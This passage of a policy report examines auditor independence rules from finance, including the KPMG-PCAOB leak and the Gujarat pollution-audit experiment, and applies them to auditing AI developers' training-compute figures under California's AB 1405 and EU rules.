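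In December 2002, while the SEC was writing its rules, Geiger and colleagues sent it their study of companies that had hired a finance chief, finance vice-president or controller. Companies that hired straight from their own auditor had larger discretionary accruals, a sign of earnings management, than those that hired from other audit firms or from outside the profession. The researchers told the SEC that this supported the new restrictions. However, in 2005 the same three researchers reported no significant difference in how accruals changed after such hires, according to the research review in *That's What Friends Are For* (Bird, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

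Other studies did find harm. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found larger abnormal accruals in 1998 and 1999 at companies that had one of their auditor's former partners as an officer or director. Lennox (2005) found that companies with executives from their audit firm were less likely to receive a going-concern warning. But neither study was limited to recent arrivals. Bird and colleagues report that studies of executives hired within a year of leaving the audit firm mostly found no significant effect.

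This casts doubt on Section 206, which covers only recent hires. The studies of recent hires may have had too few cases to detect an effect. Or the problem may come from loyalties built over a career, which a one-year cooling-off period is unlikely to remove.

Bird and colleagues studied employees below executive level, using online profiles of more than 63,000 accounting staff at large American companies between 2009 and 2013. All had worked for a public accounting firm. The researchers calculated what share of each company's group had come from its current auditor. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with a 5.5 percentage point lower chance of a misstatement in the company's accounts, a reduction of about a third from the average of 16.7%. The link was strongest for junior staff.

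Good companies may simply attract more of their auditor's staff. The paper tested this by looking at companies that had changed auditors. Former staff of the old auditor were no longer associated with better accounts, while former staff of the new one were, though only weakly. This suggests that the benefit comes from knowing how the current auditor works. The sample of changes was small, and the paper was still a draft.

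*Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* (Christensen, Omer and colleagues, 2019) found that former partners can be useful on the committee that oversees the auditor. Between 2004 and 2012, companies that had a former partner of a Big Four firm on the committee were less likely to dismiss that firm. They also had fewer later restatements and paid 3% less for the audit. These partners had all waited at least one year, as required, and American stock exchanges require three years before they count a former partner as an independent director. The results therefore don't justify abolishing waiting periods, although the researchers suggest that the periods could delay useful people from joining.

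### The inspectors who joined KPMG

Neither Section 206 nor Article 22a covers people who move from the body that inspects auditors to an audit firm. In September 2014 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits it had inspected. Three partners at KPMG's national office responded by recruiting PCAOB employees, and used them to get secret lists of the audits the board would inspect next, along with its selection criteria and the topics it would focus on. This account comes from the SEC's order, as summarised in Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019).

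One recruit, Brian Sweet, had taken many confidential files from the board. According to SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC*, a KPMG partner used some of them, about the inspection of a Spanish bank's audit, to pitch for another bank's business. But KPMG mainly used the stolen information to review the audits on the lists and revise their workpapers, the files that record what auditors did. The SEC charged former PCAOB staff and senior KPMG officials, according to its *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018).

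KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams (SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019)). Another recruit, Cynthia Holder, had led inspections at the PCAOB. A judge sentenced her to eight months in prison, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced. Prosecutors alleged that Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader still at the PCAOB, gave her lists while asking her to help him get a job at KPMG. The board strengthened its safeguards against leaks, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*.

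A similar leak would ruin the sampling of compute records described earlier, because the first auditor could correct the twelve days on the list and leave the other 108 wrong. A simple defence is to make the developer and its auditor hand over their complete records before anyone draws the sample, so that a leaked list can't help them. Inspectors should also wait before joining a firm they have inspected, because they know which kinds of error the checks tend to miss.

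### Engineers from a handful of developers

People mostly learn to read a training cluster's logs by running a cluster, and few organisations have one large enough to learn on. A compute audit firm will therefore want to hire engineers who recently worked for the developers it audits, and many of these engineers will own shares in their former employers.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between an auditor and an AI developer. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees join its audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. Auditors would have to justify and publicise any such exception. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer and would have to disclose indirect interests. Other team members could keep their shares but would have to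 disclose them.

This is looser than the EU's rule for financial auditors, which bars everyone directly involved in the audit from having material direct holdings. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, so that at least somebody is responsible.

However, a narrow task can still decide the result. Working out the utilisation of a training run is narrow and technical, but in the earlier example it determines whether California's law applies. If a former employee of the developer does it, a lead auditor who can't read the logs will probably sign whatever figure she gives him. It would be safer to have someone else work out the figure and let former employees only explain how the system works, such as where it stores its logs and what the job labels mean. Other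 engineers can test those explanations against the raw logs.

The look-back should also be based on the training run instead of a fixed period. An engineer who wrote a developer's rule for labelling experiments could leave in March 2026 and audit the developer a year later, while it still uses her rule. She should not audit any run she worked on, or any record-keeping system she built that is still in use.

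### What a one-year wait would cost

An obvious objection to waiting periods is that the field has too few experts to spare any. How many a waiting period would exclude depends heavily on whether engineers who leave a developer must wait before auditing only that developer or before auditing any developer. Suppose audit firms employ 40 engineers who can do this work, ten from each of four developers, and half of each ten left their developer within the past year. A one-year wait that covered only an engineer's former employer would exclude five of the 40 from each developer's audit, while one that covered all developers would exclude 20 from every audit.

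| Look-back rule | Engineers available to audit any one developer |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One year, former employer only | 35 |
| Permanent, former employer only | 30 |
| One year, all developers | 20 |

A one-year look-back limited to the former employer excludes an eighth of the pool, and even a permanent one excludes only a quarter. The loss would be larger if most engineers had worked for two or three of the developers. A small audit firm whose staff had all just left the same developer would also lose more, since it could not audit that developer for a year. But as long as other qualified firms exist, the shortage of experts does not justify dropping the look-back.

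An auditor who used to work for a rival developer and still owns its shares might gain by reporting that the audited company exceeded a legal threshold. The EU's ban covers shares in the audited company and some related companies, but it does not mention shares in competitors. Compute auditors should therefore disclose their shares in every developer, including those they do not audit.

The wait after leaving an audit firm is harder on engineers than on accountants. In the old survey of accountants, 59% of those who resigned joined a company that their firm did not audit. A compute auditor who had checked all four developers in the past year would have no unaudited developer to join, so a ban on any job with a recent client would shut her out of the industry's main employers for a year. Good engineers might then refuse to become auditors. The audit firm could pay her during the wait, but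 at an assumed salary of $400,000 this would cost 40% of the price of a second-level audit.

Section 206 largely avoids this drawback by covering only senior posts that influence the accounts. A similar rule for compute auditors could cover the people who decide what the developer counts and what it reports to regulators, and let former auditors take other jobs there, such as chip design. But job titles would be a poor guide to who these people are, because a junior engineer who labels training runs can change the compute total.

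### Shares and promises

A waiting period does not remove a former employee's financial interest in a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that many developers are private companies, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Private companies also often award stock units that turn into shares only if the company lists on a stock exchange or is sold. An engineer could hold $2 million of these units without owning a share, and she would still lose $100,000 if a damaging audit cut the developer's value by 5%.

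Employees earn unvested shares by staying and usually lose them when they leave. But a developer could let a departing engineer keep hers, and so keep some influence over her after she becomes an auditor. The SEC's older rule on former partners who still have an interest in their audit firm is a good model because it applies for as long as they have that interest. An engineer should not decide any figure in a developer's audit until she has sold or given up everything whose value depends on that developer.

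Job promises are harder to control. Since 1991 the American profession's ethics rules have required auditors to leave an audit while they consider a job with the client. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board added that they must tell their firm about such talks and that the firm must then review their work on the client's audit. These rules rely on auditors to report themselves, and the MicroStrategy manager broke the profession's rule when he sought his job. A client could also hire an auditor as a consultant, or its head of computing could tell her to get in touch when her year is up, which she would probably not think to report as a negotiation.

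Rechecking old audits would help. Whenever an engineer joins a developer she has audited, however long she waited, another firm could recalculate a random sample of days from her last audit there. The developer would have to keep its raw logs for a few years. The engineer would know during the audit that taking a job with the developer would trigger the check.

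## Who should choose, pay and inspect the auditor?

Auditors tend to lean towards whoever hires them, as Moore's experiment suggested. Consulting bans, rotation and waiting periods do not remove that bias, because the audited company still pays the auditor. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have not changed who pays, but they have given the hiring to directors instead of managers and had public bodies inspect the audit firms. The EU also restricts how much of a firm's income may come from one client.

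### Directors who hire the auditor

Before 2002, a company's managers often chose the firm that would check their figures. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the choice to the audit committee of each listed company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles disagreements between the auditor and the managers. Committee members must be directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay for board work and are not affiliated with it. They can hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these rules.

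A finance director therefore can't dismiss an auditor he dislikes for being strict. He can still complain to the committee, whose members see much less of the auditor's daily work than he does. The committee also pays the auditor with the company's money, so the auditor still loses income if the company switches to another firm.

Section 301 also requires a confidential channel through which employees can anonymously report concerns about the accounts. Such a channel might be even more useful in a compute audit, because an undeclared training run leaves no trace in the records that a developer chooses to hand over, but the engineers who ran it know about it.

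### The inspectors in 2026

The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the files to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

Audit firms do not choose this inspector and provide little of its funding. Most of the money comes from a compulsory levy, which the SEC (2026) set at $306.0 million for the year, with $280.3 million from public companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers.

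The levy makes the board independent of the firms, but the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In January 2026 the SEC cut the budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the levy by 18.4%. It also cut the enforcement unit by 15%, according to Bloomberg's *SEC targets auditing bad actors with new enforcement team* (2026). Discipline had already slowed after the board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 auditing cases that year before she left and five after.

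The SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, as the PCAOB's new chairman. In June he outlined a plan to change the board's inspections (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Inspectors would spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). On 2 November the SEC approved changes to the quality control standard on which the plan rests. The board had also proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso (2026), *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

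The case for the new approach is reasonable, because one bad procedure can spoil hundreds of audits and inspectors can read only a few files. But the public may learn less, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. In the spring, it asked what inspection reports should contain under the new approach, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

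The board still disciplines firms, though in August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In early November it carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported. On 10 November it divided its enforcement staff into five units, one of them called the Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026), in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). Whatever that unit does, the board has authority over accounting firms that audit public companies and brokers, not over compute auditors.

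The SEC has built up its own enforcement against auditors. It formed a group for this in March and absorbed it into a larger accounting unit in August, according to Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* (2026). Ryan Wolfe, the enforcement division's chief accountant, expected the March group to look for fundamental failures, such as an audit that no second partner had reviewed, and not to second-guess auditors' judgments (Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*).

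At the end of 2026, the PCAOB still has all its legal powers, but it has less money and plans to look less closely at individual audits. This would be a poor model for inspecting compute auditors, because an auditor chooses between 30% and 35% utilisation within a single audit, and an inspector who checked only that the firm had a procedure for estimating utilisation would accept either figure. There will also be few compute audits at first, so inspectors could read every file.

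Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. After this year's cuts, it also seems wise to fix its budget for several years at a time.

### When one client supplies 15% of the income

An auditor with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. EU law therefore has a rule on fee dependence, the share of an audit firm's total income that comes from one client. (The 70% cap is a different rule, which compares a client's non-audit fees with its audit fees.)

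*Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (Jaceczko, 2025) describes what must happen when a public-interest entity has supplied more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years. The firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss with it the threats to independence and the safeguards against them. The committee must consider having another auditor review the audit before the firm issues its report, but it may decide against this. If the client's share stays above 15%, the committee must decide on "objective grounds" whether the firm may continue, for two more years at most.

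The 15% threshold triggers extra scrutiny but does not ban anything by itself. A firm could earn half its income from one client for three years before it had to tell anyone, and then perhaps keep the audit for another two. After that, it would have to give up the client unless it had found other income. The United Kingdom is stricter, and bars a firm from auditing a listed company that it expects will regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's income.

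Jaceczko argues that objective grounds must be temporary and open to outside checking, and that managers' preferences or convenience do not qualify. On that reading, a committee could not keep a compute auditor that lacks independence just because qualified firms are scarce, since the scarcity would probably last for years.

The largest accounting firms have so many clients that the rule hardly affects them. A new firm that does nothing except compute audits would struggle with it. If the firm has *n* clients that pay equal fees, each supplies 1/*n* of its income:

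1/6 ≈ 16.7%

1/7 ≈ 14.3%

The firm therefore needs at least seven clients. In their survey of outside assessments, Brundage and colleagues name developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Amazon. A specialist firm would have to audit all seven, leaving no clients for a competitor. If two firms split them four and three, each client would supply 25% of the first firm's income or 33% of the second's.

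Unequal fees make this harder. Suppose one developer buys a second-level audit for $1 million and the firm's other clients buy lowest-level audits for $450,000 each, the middle of the estimated range. The firm would need thirteen of these smaller clients to bring the large one under 15% of its total fees.

A compute auditor could also meet the limit by doing other work. To accept a $1 million fee, it would need a total income of about $6.7 million, which large accounting and engineering firms easily exceed. But if the other $5.7 million came from advising AI developers, the firm would comply with the rule and still depend on the AI industry for all its income.

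### The experiment in Gujarat

Under all the rules discussed so far, the client pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required the most polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

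Gujarat already had strict rules on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten in the EU. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

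The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
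- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other plants stayed under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked a sample of these plants but did not use the results to judge their auditors.

Dust from boiler chimneys shows the difference best. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit, but the re-checks put 59% over it. The false reports also clustered in a narrow band just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

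| Share of dust readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

An auditor inventing a figure has good reason to put it slightly below the limit, because the plant then appears legal and a very low figure might make the regulator curious. Duflo and colleagues considered whether the clustering of reported figures there could be innocent, either because plants cleaned up just enough to comply or because the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. In both cases the re-checks would also have clustered slightly below the limit, and they did not.

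Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about four fifths but did not end false reporting, as the 39% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of the 34 in the second year). The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one. When the researchers measured these firms' errors against the re-checks, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. This is good evidence that the old system did not simply attract dishonest people, and that most of the firms could do the job properly when the arrangement rewarded it.

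The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at nearly all the plants, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall came almost entirely from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the penalties used by the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under one and a half times. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for much of the average effect, which roughly halves when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

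The study's main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but other things might have changed then too. Two years is also a short time, and the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

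### Just under 10^26

California's law on frontier models creates a similar incentive, because a developer that reports 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt and one that reports 1.01 × 10^26 is not. The incentive is stronger than in Gujarat in one respect, because the new duties all begin at the threshold, whereas Gujarat's penalties grew with the excess. It is weaker in another, because crossing the threshold is legal and brings only extra work and scrutiny.

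The problem would arise mainly with models near the compute threshold, which are more likely to come from smaller developers or to be the mid-sized models of larger ones. A developer whose run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP gains nothing if a friendly auditor takes 15% off the figure. In the EU, the 30% tolerance would make a figure just under the threshold easier to defend.

Regulators could plot all the reported figures and look for bunching between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26, the range that corresponds to the band in the Gujarat study. Bunching wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, because a developer may legally plan a training run to stop at 9 × 10^25. As in Gujarat, only re-checks could distinguish false reports from accurate ones.

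A simple calculation shows how re-checks and client numbers work together. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and one of them will leave unless the auditor accepts 30% utilisation when the logs show 35%. If the auditor refuses, it keeps *n* − 1 fees. If it accepts, the regulator re-checks the audit with probability *p* and, on finding the error, withdraws the auditor's licence. The auditor can then expect (1 − *p*) × *n* fees on average. Honesty pays better when

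n − 1 > (1 − p) × n, which simplifies to p × n > 1

If the regulator re-checks 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, honesty is more profitable than misreporting only for an auditor with more than five clients. For an auditor with two clients, the regulator would have to re-check more than half of the audits. But if the regulator assigns the auditor and the client can't leave, the auditor loses no money by refusing to misreport, so even a small chance of a re-check makes honesty more profitable.

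This overestimates how many errors re-checks would expose, especially close to the legal line, and leaves out future fees and bribes. Still, it suggests why assigning auditors should be combined with re-checking their work, and why a system where developers choose their auditors would need to re-check far more than a fifth of the audits.

### Four ways to pay a compute auditor

Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessors are currently funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. They worry that competition for those companies' contracts will turn audits into "rubber stamping". They list alternatives including levies, funds run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large business customers. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence (the Gujarat study is one of the few exceptions), but they think payment by regulators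 or insurers deserves particular attention.

Insurers are the less convincing choice for compute audits. An insurer wants to know how likely a model is to cause a costly accident, and whether training took 9.3 × 10^25 or 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP hardly matters for that estimate, although it does matter to a regulator.

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, nobody has to set up a new institution, and the developer can hire a firm it trusts with its secrets. But Gujarat's old system worked this way. Duflo and colleagues also mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

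A pooled fund would end the commercial tie between auditors and the companies they audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

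Seven second-level compute audits would cost about $7 million in total, less than the smallest single contribution, so a levy for audits alone could be a tenth of the proposed rate or lower. Choosing what to levy is harder. A developer that rents its chips may have little capital spending, so it would pay almost nothing under a levy on capital spending. A levy on declared training compute would include that developer but would give every developer another reason to declare less. Total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, looks like a better base.

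Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, to start the fund. This might be quick to set up, but a developer could stop contributing after a bad report, and the companies could influence who sits on the fund's board. The levy that supports the PCAOB avoids the first problem because companies have to pay it by law.

A regulator could also assign the auditors, whoever pays them. It could draw a name from a list of qualified firms without conflicts of interest and bill the developer a fixed price. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, but the fixed fee was generous. If a regulator set the price of a compute audit below its cost, auditors would copy the developer's figure instead of reading the logs.

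Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an auditor would surely need time to learn a training cluster. Developers will also object to showing secrets to a firm they did not choose. They could have the right to raise objections with the regulator on stated security grounds, but an unrestricted veto would let them reject auditors until they got the one they wanted.

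A fourth option is for philanthropy to fund the auditor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits from them. An auditor funded this way has no fee to protect by being lenient. However, METR and similar groups still need developers to give them access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model, and this pressure also applies to assessors whom developers don't pay. Free credits are also worth money, even when an evaluator uses them only for tests.

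Donors can also change their minds, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient. Some donors may own shares in developers, and others may want AI development slowed. Neither group should choose who decides whether a company has crossed a legal threshold.

| Who pays and who chooses | What an honest auditor could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does both | The client's fees | Developers can shop for a lenient firm |
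| A pooled fund does both | Future work from the fund | Companies may control or leave the fund |
| A regulator assigns, at a fixed price | Little, if it can't be dismissed | A poor price or a weak regulator spoils it |
| Donors pay, and the developer grants access | Access to the next model | Too little money, and no right of entry |

The best-supported combination is to pay auditors from a compulsory levy, assign them for several years, and frequently re-check their work. The evidence is one experiment with textile factories, where a visitor could measure the pollution directly. A compute auditor depends much more on the developer's own records, so it would also need a legal right to see the logs. Otherwise, the developer could punish a strict auditor by being slow to help.

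### Who would act as the audit committee?

Many AI developers are private companies, which Section 301 does not cover. Even at a listed developer such as Google's parent, Alphabet, the section concerns the firm that audits the financial accounts, so the audit committee has no duty under it to choose whoever checks a training compute figure.

Some developers have bodies that might take this on. OpenAI has a safety and security committee, drawn from the board of the non-profit that controls it. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors. A developer without such a body could appoint a few independent directors. Section 301 is a good checklist for such a body: its members take no other money from the company, it has its own budget, the auditor reports to it directly, and staff can write to it anonymously. Investors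 who sit on a private company's board would often violate the spirit of the first requirement, since they may have a large financial stake in the audit's result.

A deeper problem is that even the most upright audit committee works for the shareholders. Shareholders lose money when a company's profits turn out to be false, but they have much less reason to mind a training compute figure that is too low, because it may save the company work and keep it outside a law. The EU's fines give them some interest in accuracy, but only if somebody finds the error. Regulators and the public need the true figure, and they have no seat on the board.

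For this reason the regulator, or a fund that answers to it, should hire the compute auditor, set its pay and decide whether to replace it. The regulator should also decide whether an auditor that depends heavily on the developer's fees may stay, a decision that the EU's 15% rule leaves to the client's audit committee. A committee inside the developer could still receive the auditor's reports, run the anonymous channel and overrule a cluster manager who refuses to hand over logs.

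## What independence rules already apply to AI auditors?

AI auditors have had rules of their own for only a few months, mainly in California, whereas lawmakers built up the rules for financial auditors over decades. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates anyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit, and SB 813, which lets auditors apply to the state for recognition of their expertise. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

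### What AB 1405 asks of an auditor

California's AB 1405, as passed (CalMatters, 2026), defines an AI auditor as any person or firm that assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency must publish each auditor's details and run a website where people can report misconduct.

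The law gave the agency until 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom moved that deadline to 1 December 2027 in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), but the order did not change the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins in 2029. Registration will therefore be voluntary for thirteen months, and during that time the independence rules will bind only auditors who register.

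AB 1405's general standard bars an auditor from doing an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie to the client "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence or objectivity. The SEC's test is similar but depends on what a reasonable investor would conclude, while AB 1405 doesn't specify whose expectations count. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a forbidden interest. Some exception like this is unavoidable while clients pay for audits, but it also helps an auditor that earns all its income from one developer. The EU's 15% rule would at least require that auditor to discuss the problem with the client's audit committee.

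The 2025 drafts disqualified an auditor that had any financial interest in the client other than the audit fee. The final standard covers more kinds of ties but is less strict about financial interests, since an auditor could argue that a few shares would not affect its judgment.

AB 1405 also bans self-review. An auditor may not evaluate any system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. This ban has no time limit, so a firm that built a developer's compute accounting system could never audit that system. The EU regulation, by contrast, allows a firm that installed a client's financial controls in 2025 to audit the accounts for 2027.

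The ban is in tension with AB 1405's requirements for audit reports, which must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each fault the auditor finds. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's records leave out jobs that crashed and restarted, and recommends a way of counting them. The next year, it will audit a method it proposed. AB 1405 doesn't settle whether such a recommendation amounts to "materially" designing the method. Alles and colleagues described the same difficulty in financial auditing.

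The remaining standards are more general. Auditors must use impartial judgment, and the team must collectively have the skills for the job. Auditors must also follow any other professional standards the agency adopts, so the agency could in principle add stricter rules without new legislation.

### The twelve-month wait that lawmakers dropped

Under the final law, a person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client "while participating in the audit", but may do so once the audit ends.

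Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), the bill as introduced in February 2025 barred an auditor from accepting employment with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. In April the committee also barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Both rules were still in the bill that July, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gave their purpose as "to prevent possible collusion".

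The Senate Appropriations Committee kept the bill from advancing in August 2025, and Bauer-Kahan, its author, rewrote it in 2026. The new version kept a form of the look-back but dropped the waiting period before an auditor could join a client.

Suppose an engineer finishes checking a developer's compute figure on 1 March 2029:

| Rule | Earliest date she could accept a job with the developer |
|---|---|
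| AB 1405 as passed | 2 March 2029 |
| AB 1405 as drafted in 2025 | 1 March 2030 |
| EU rule for a key partner taking a senior post | 1 March 2031 |

Someone who audits the developer every spring is also free to discuss a job with it every summer and return to audit it the following year. The general standard might exclude her, because an open job offer is a tie that could impair her objectivity, but only if somebody knew about the offer.

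One possible reason for the change is that California has long refused to enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs, and the 2025 draft had to override that part of the state's code explicitly. The draft was also badly worded, because it restricted future employment but applied to "an enrolled AI auditor", which could be a whole corporation. The final law refers to individuals, which makes it clearer who must comply, but it requires much less of them.

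Lawmakers narrowed the look-back too. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, during the previous 12 months, the client employed them in a post with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. A developer's former chip designer could therefore help audit its safety testing straight away, which seems sensible. The engineer from the previous section, who wrote a developer's rule for labelling experiments and left in March 2026, is a harder case. The look-back would let her audit the developer from March 2027, even if it still used her rule. The ban on self-review might stop her, but it covers work that "the auditor" did for the client, and if she joins an audit firm, the auditor is arguably the firm. The look-back also covers only people whom the client employed, so only the general standard applies to contractors who worked beside them.

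### A separate door for accountants

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting all the requirements listed above when they do attestation or assurance work. To qualify, they must comply with the state's accountancy law and with the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association.

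This is less of a loophole than it may look, because the AICPA code requires independence and the profession's rules already restrict job talks with clients. Accountants also risk losing a licence they need for the rest of their work. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued for this kind of auditor, a professional whose certification exposes them to real consequences for misconduct.

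But the clause deems accountants to meet every requirement on the list, including the duty to follow any further standards the agency sets. If the agency later adopted a fee cap or a limit on how long an engineer may audit the same developer, accounting firms, including the large ones that also have consulting businesses, could argue that they already complied and didn't need to change anything.

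The clause also covers competence. An accounting firm would meet California's skills requirement by meeting the accounting profession's own requirement, which predates the need to audit training clusters. If someone complains about an accountant, the Government Operations Agency can notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates under its existing procedures.

### What the law leaves out

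AB 1405 has no fee cap, so an auditor may earn any amount from a client for other work unless the amount itself breaches the general standard. It also doesn't limit how many years a person or firm may audit the same client. It has no list of banned services and relies on the general standard and the self-review ban instead. The SEC has both broad principles and a list of banned services.

The most important gap in AB 1405 is that it doesn't require the agency to inspect audit files. The agency may investigate an auditor when it receives a report of misconduct. For a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints will rarely expose a lenient compute audit, because the developer is happy with the result and outsiders never see the logs. The auditor's own staff would be the best source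 of reports, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation for reporting.

Money may be part of the explanation. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, or 1% to 3% of the PCAOB's budget. Registration fees can cover the agency's reasonable costs, but if 50 auditors shared $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A lowest-level audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, brings in only $300,000 to $600,000, so a fee that also covered inspections might drive out small specialist firms.

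Two of AB 1405's record-keeping and reporting rules would help a compute audit. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, which would let someone recalculate a utilisation figure long afterwards. Their reports must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, so an auditor who saw only two of a developer's five clusters would have to say so. However, AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give this report to the client, who would already know about the clusters the auditor didn't see.

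### Is a compute audit a "covered AI audit"?

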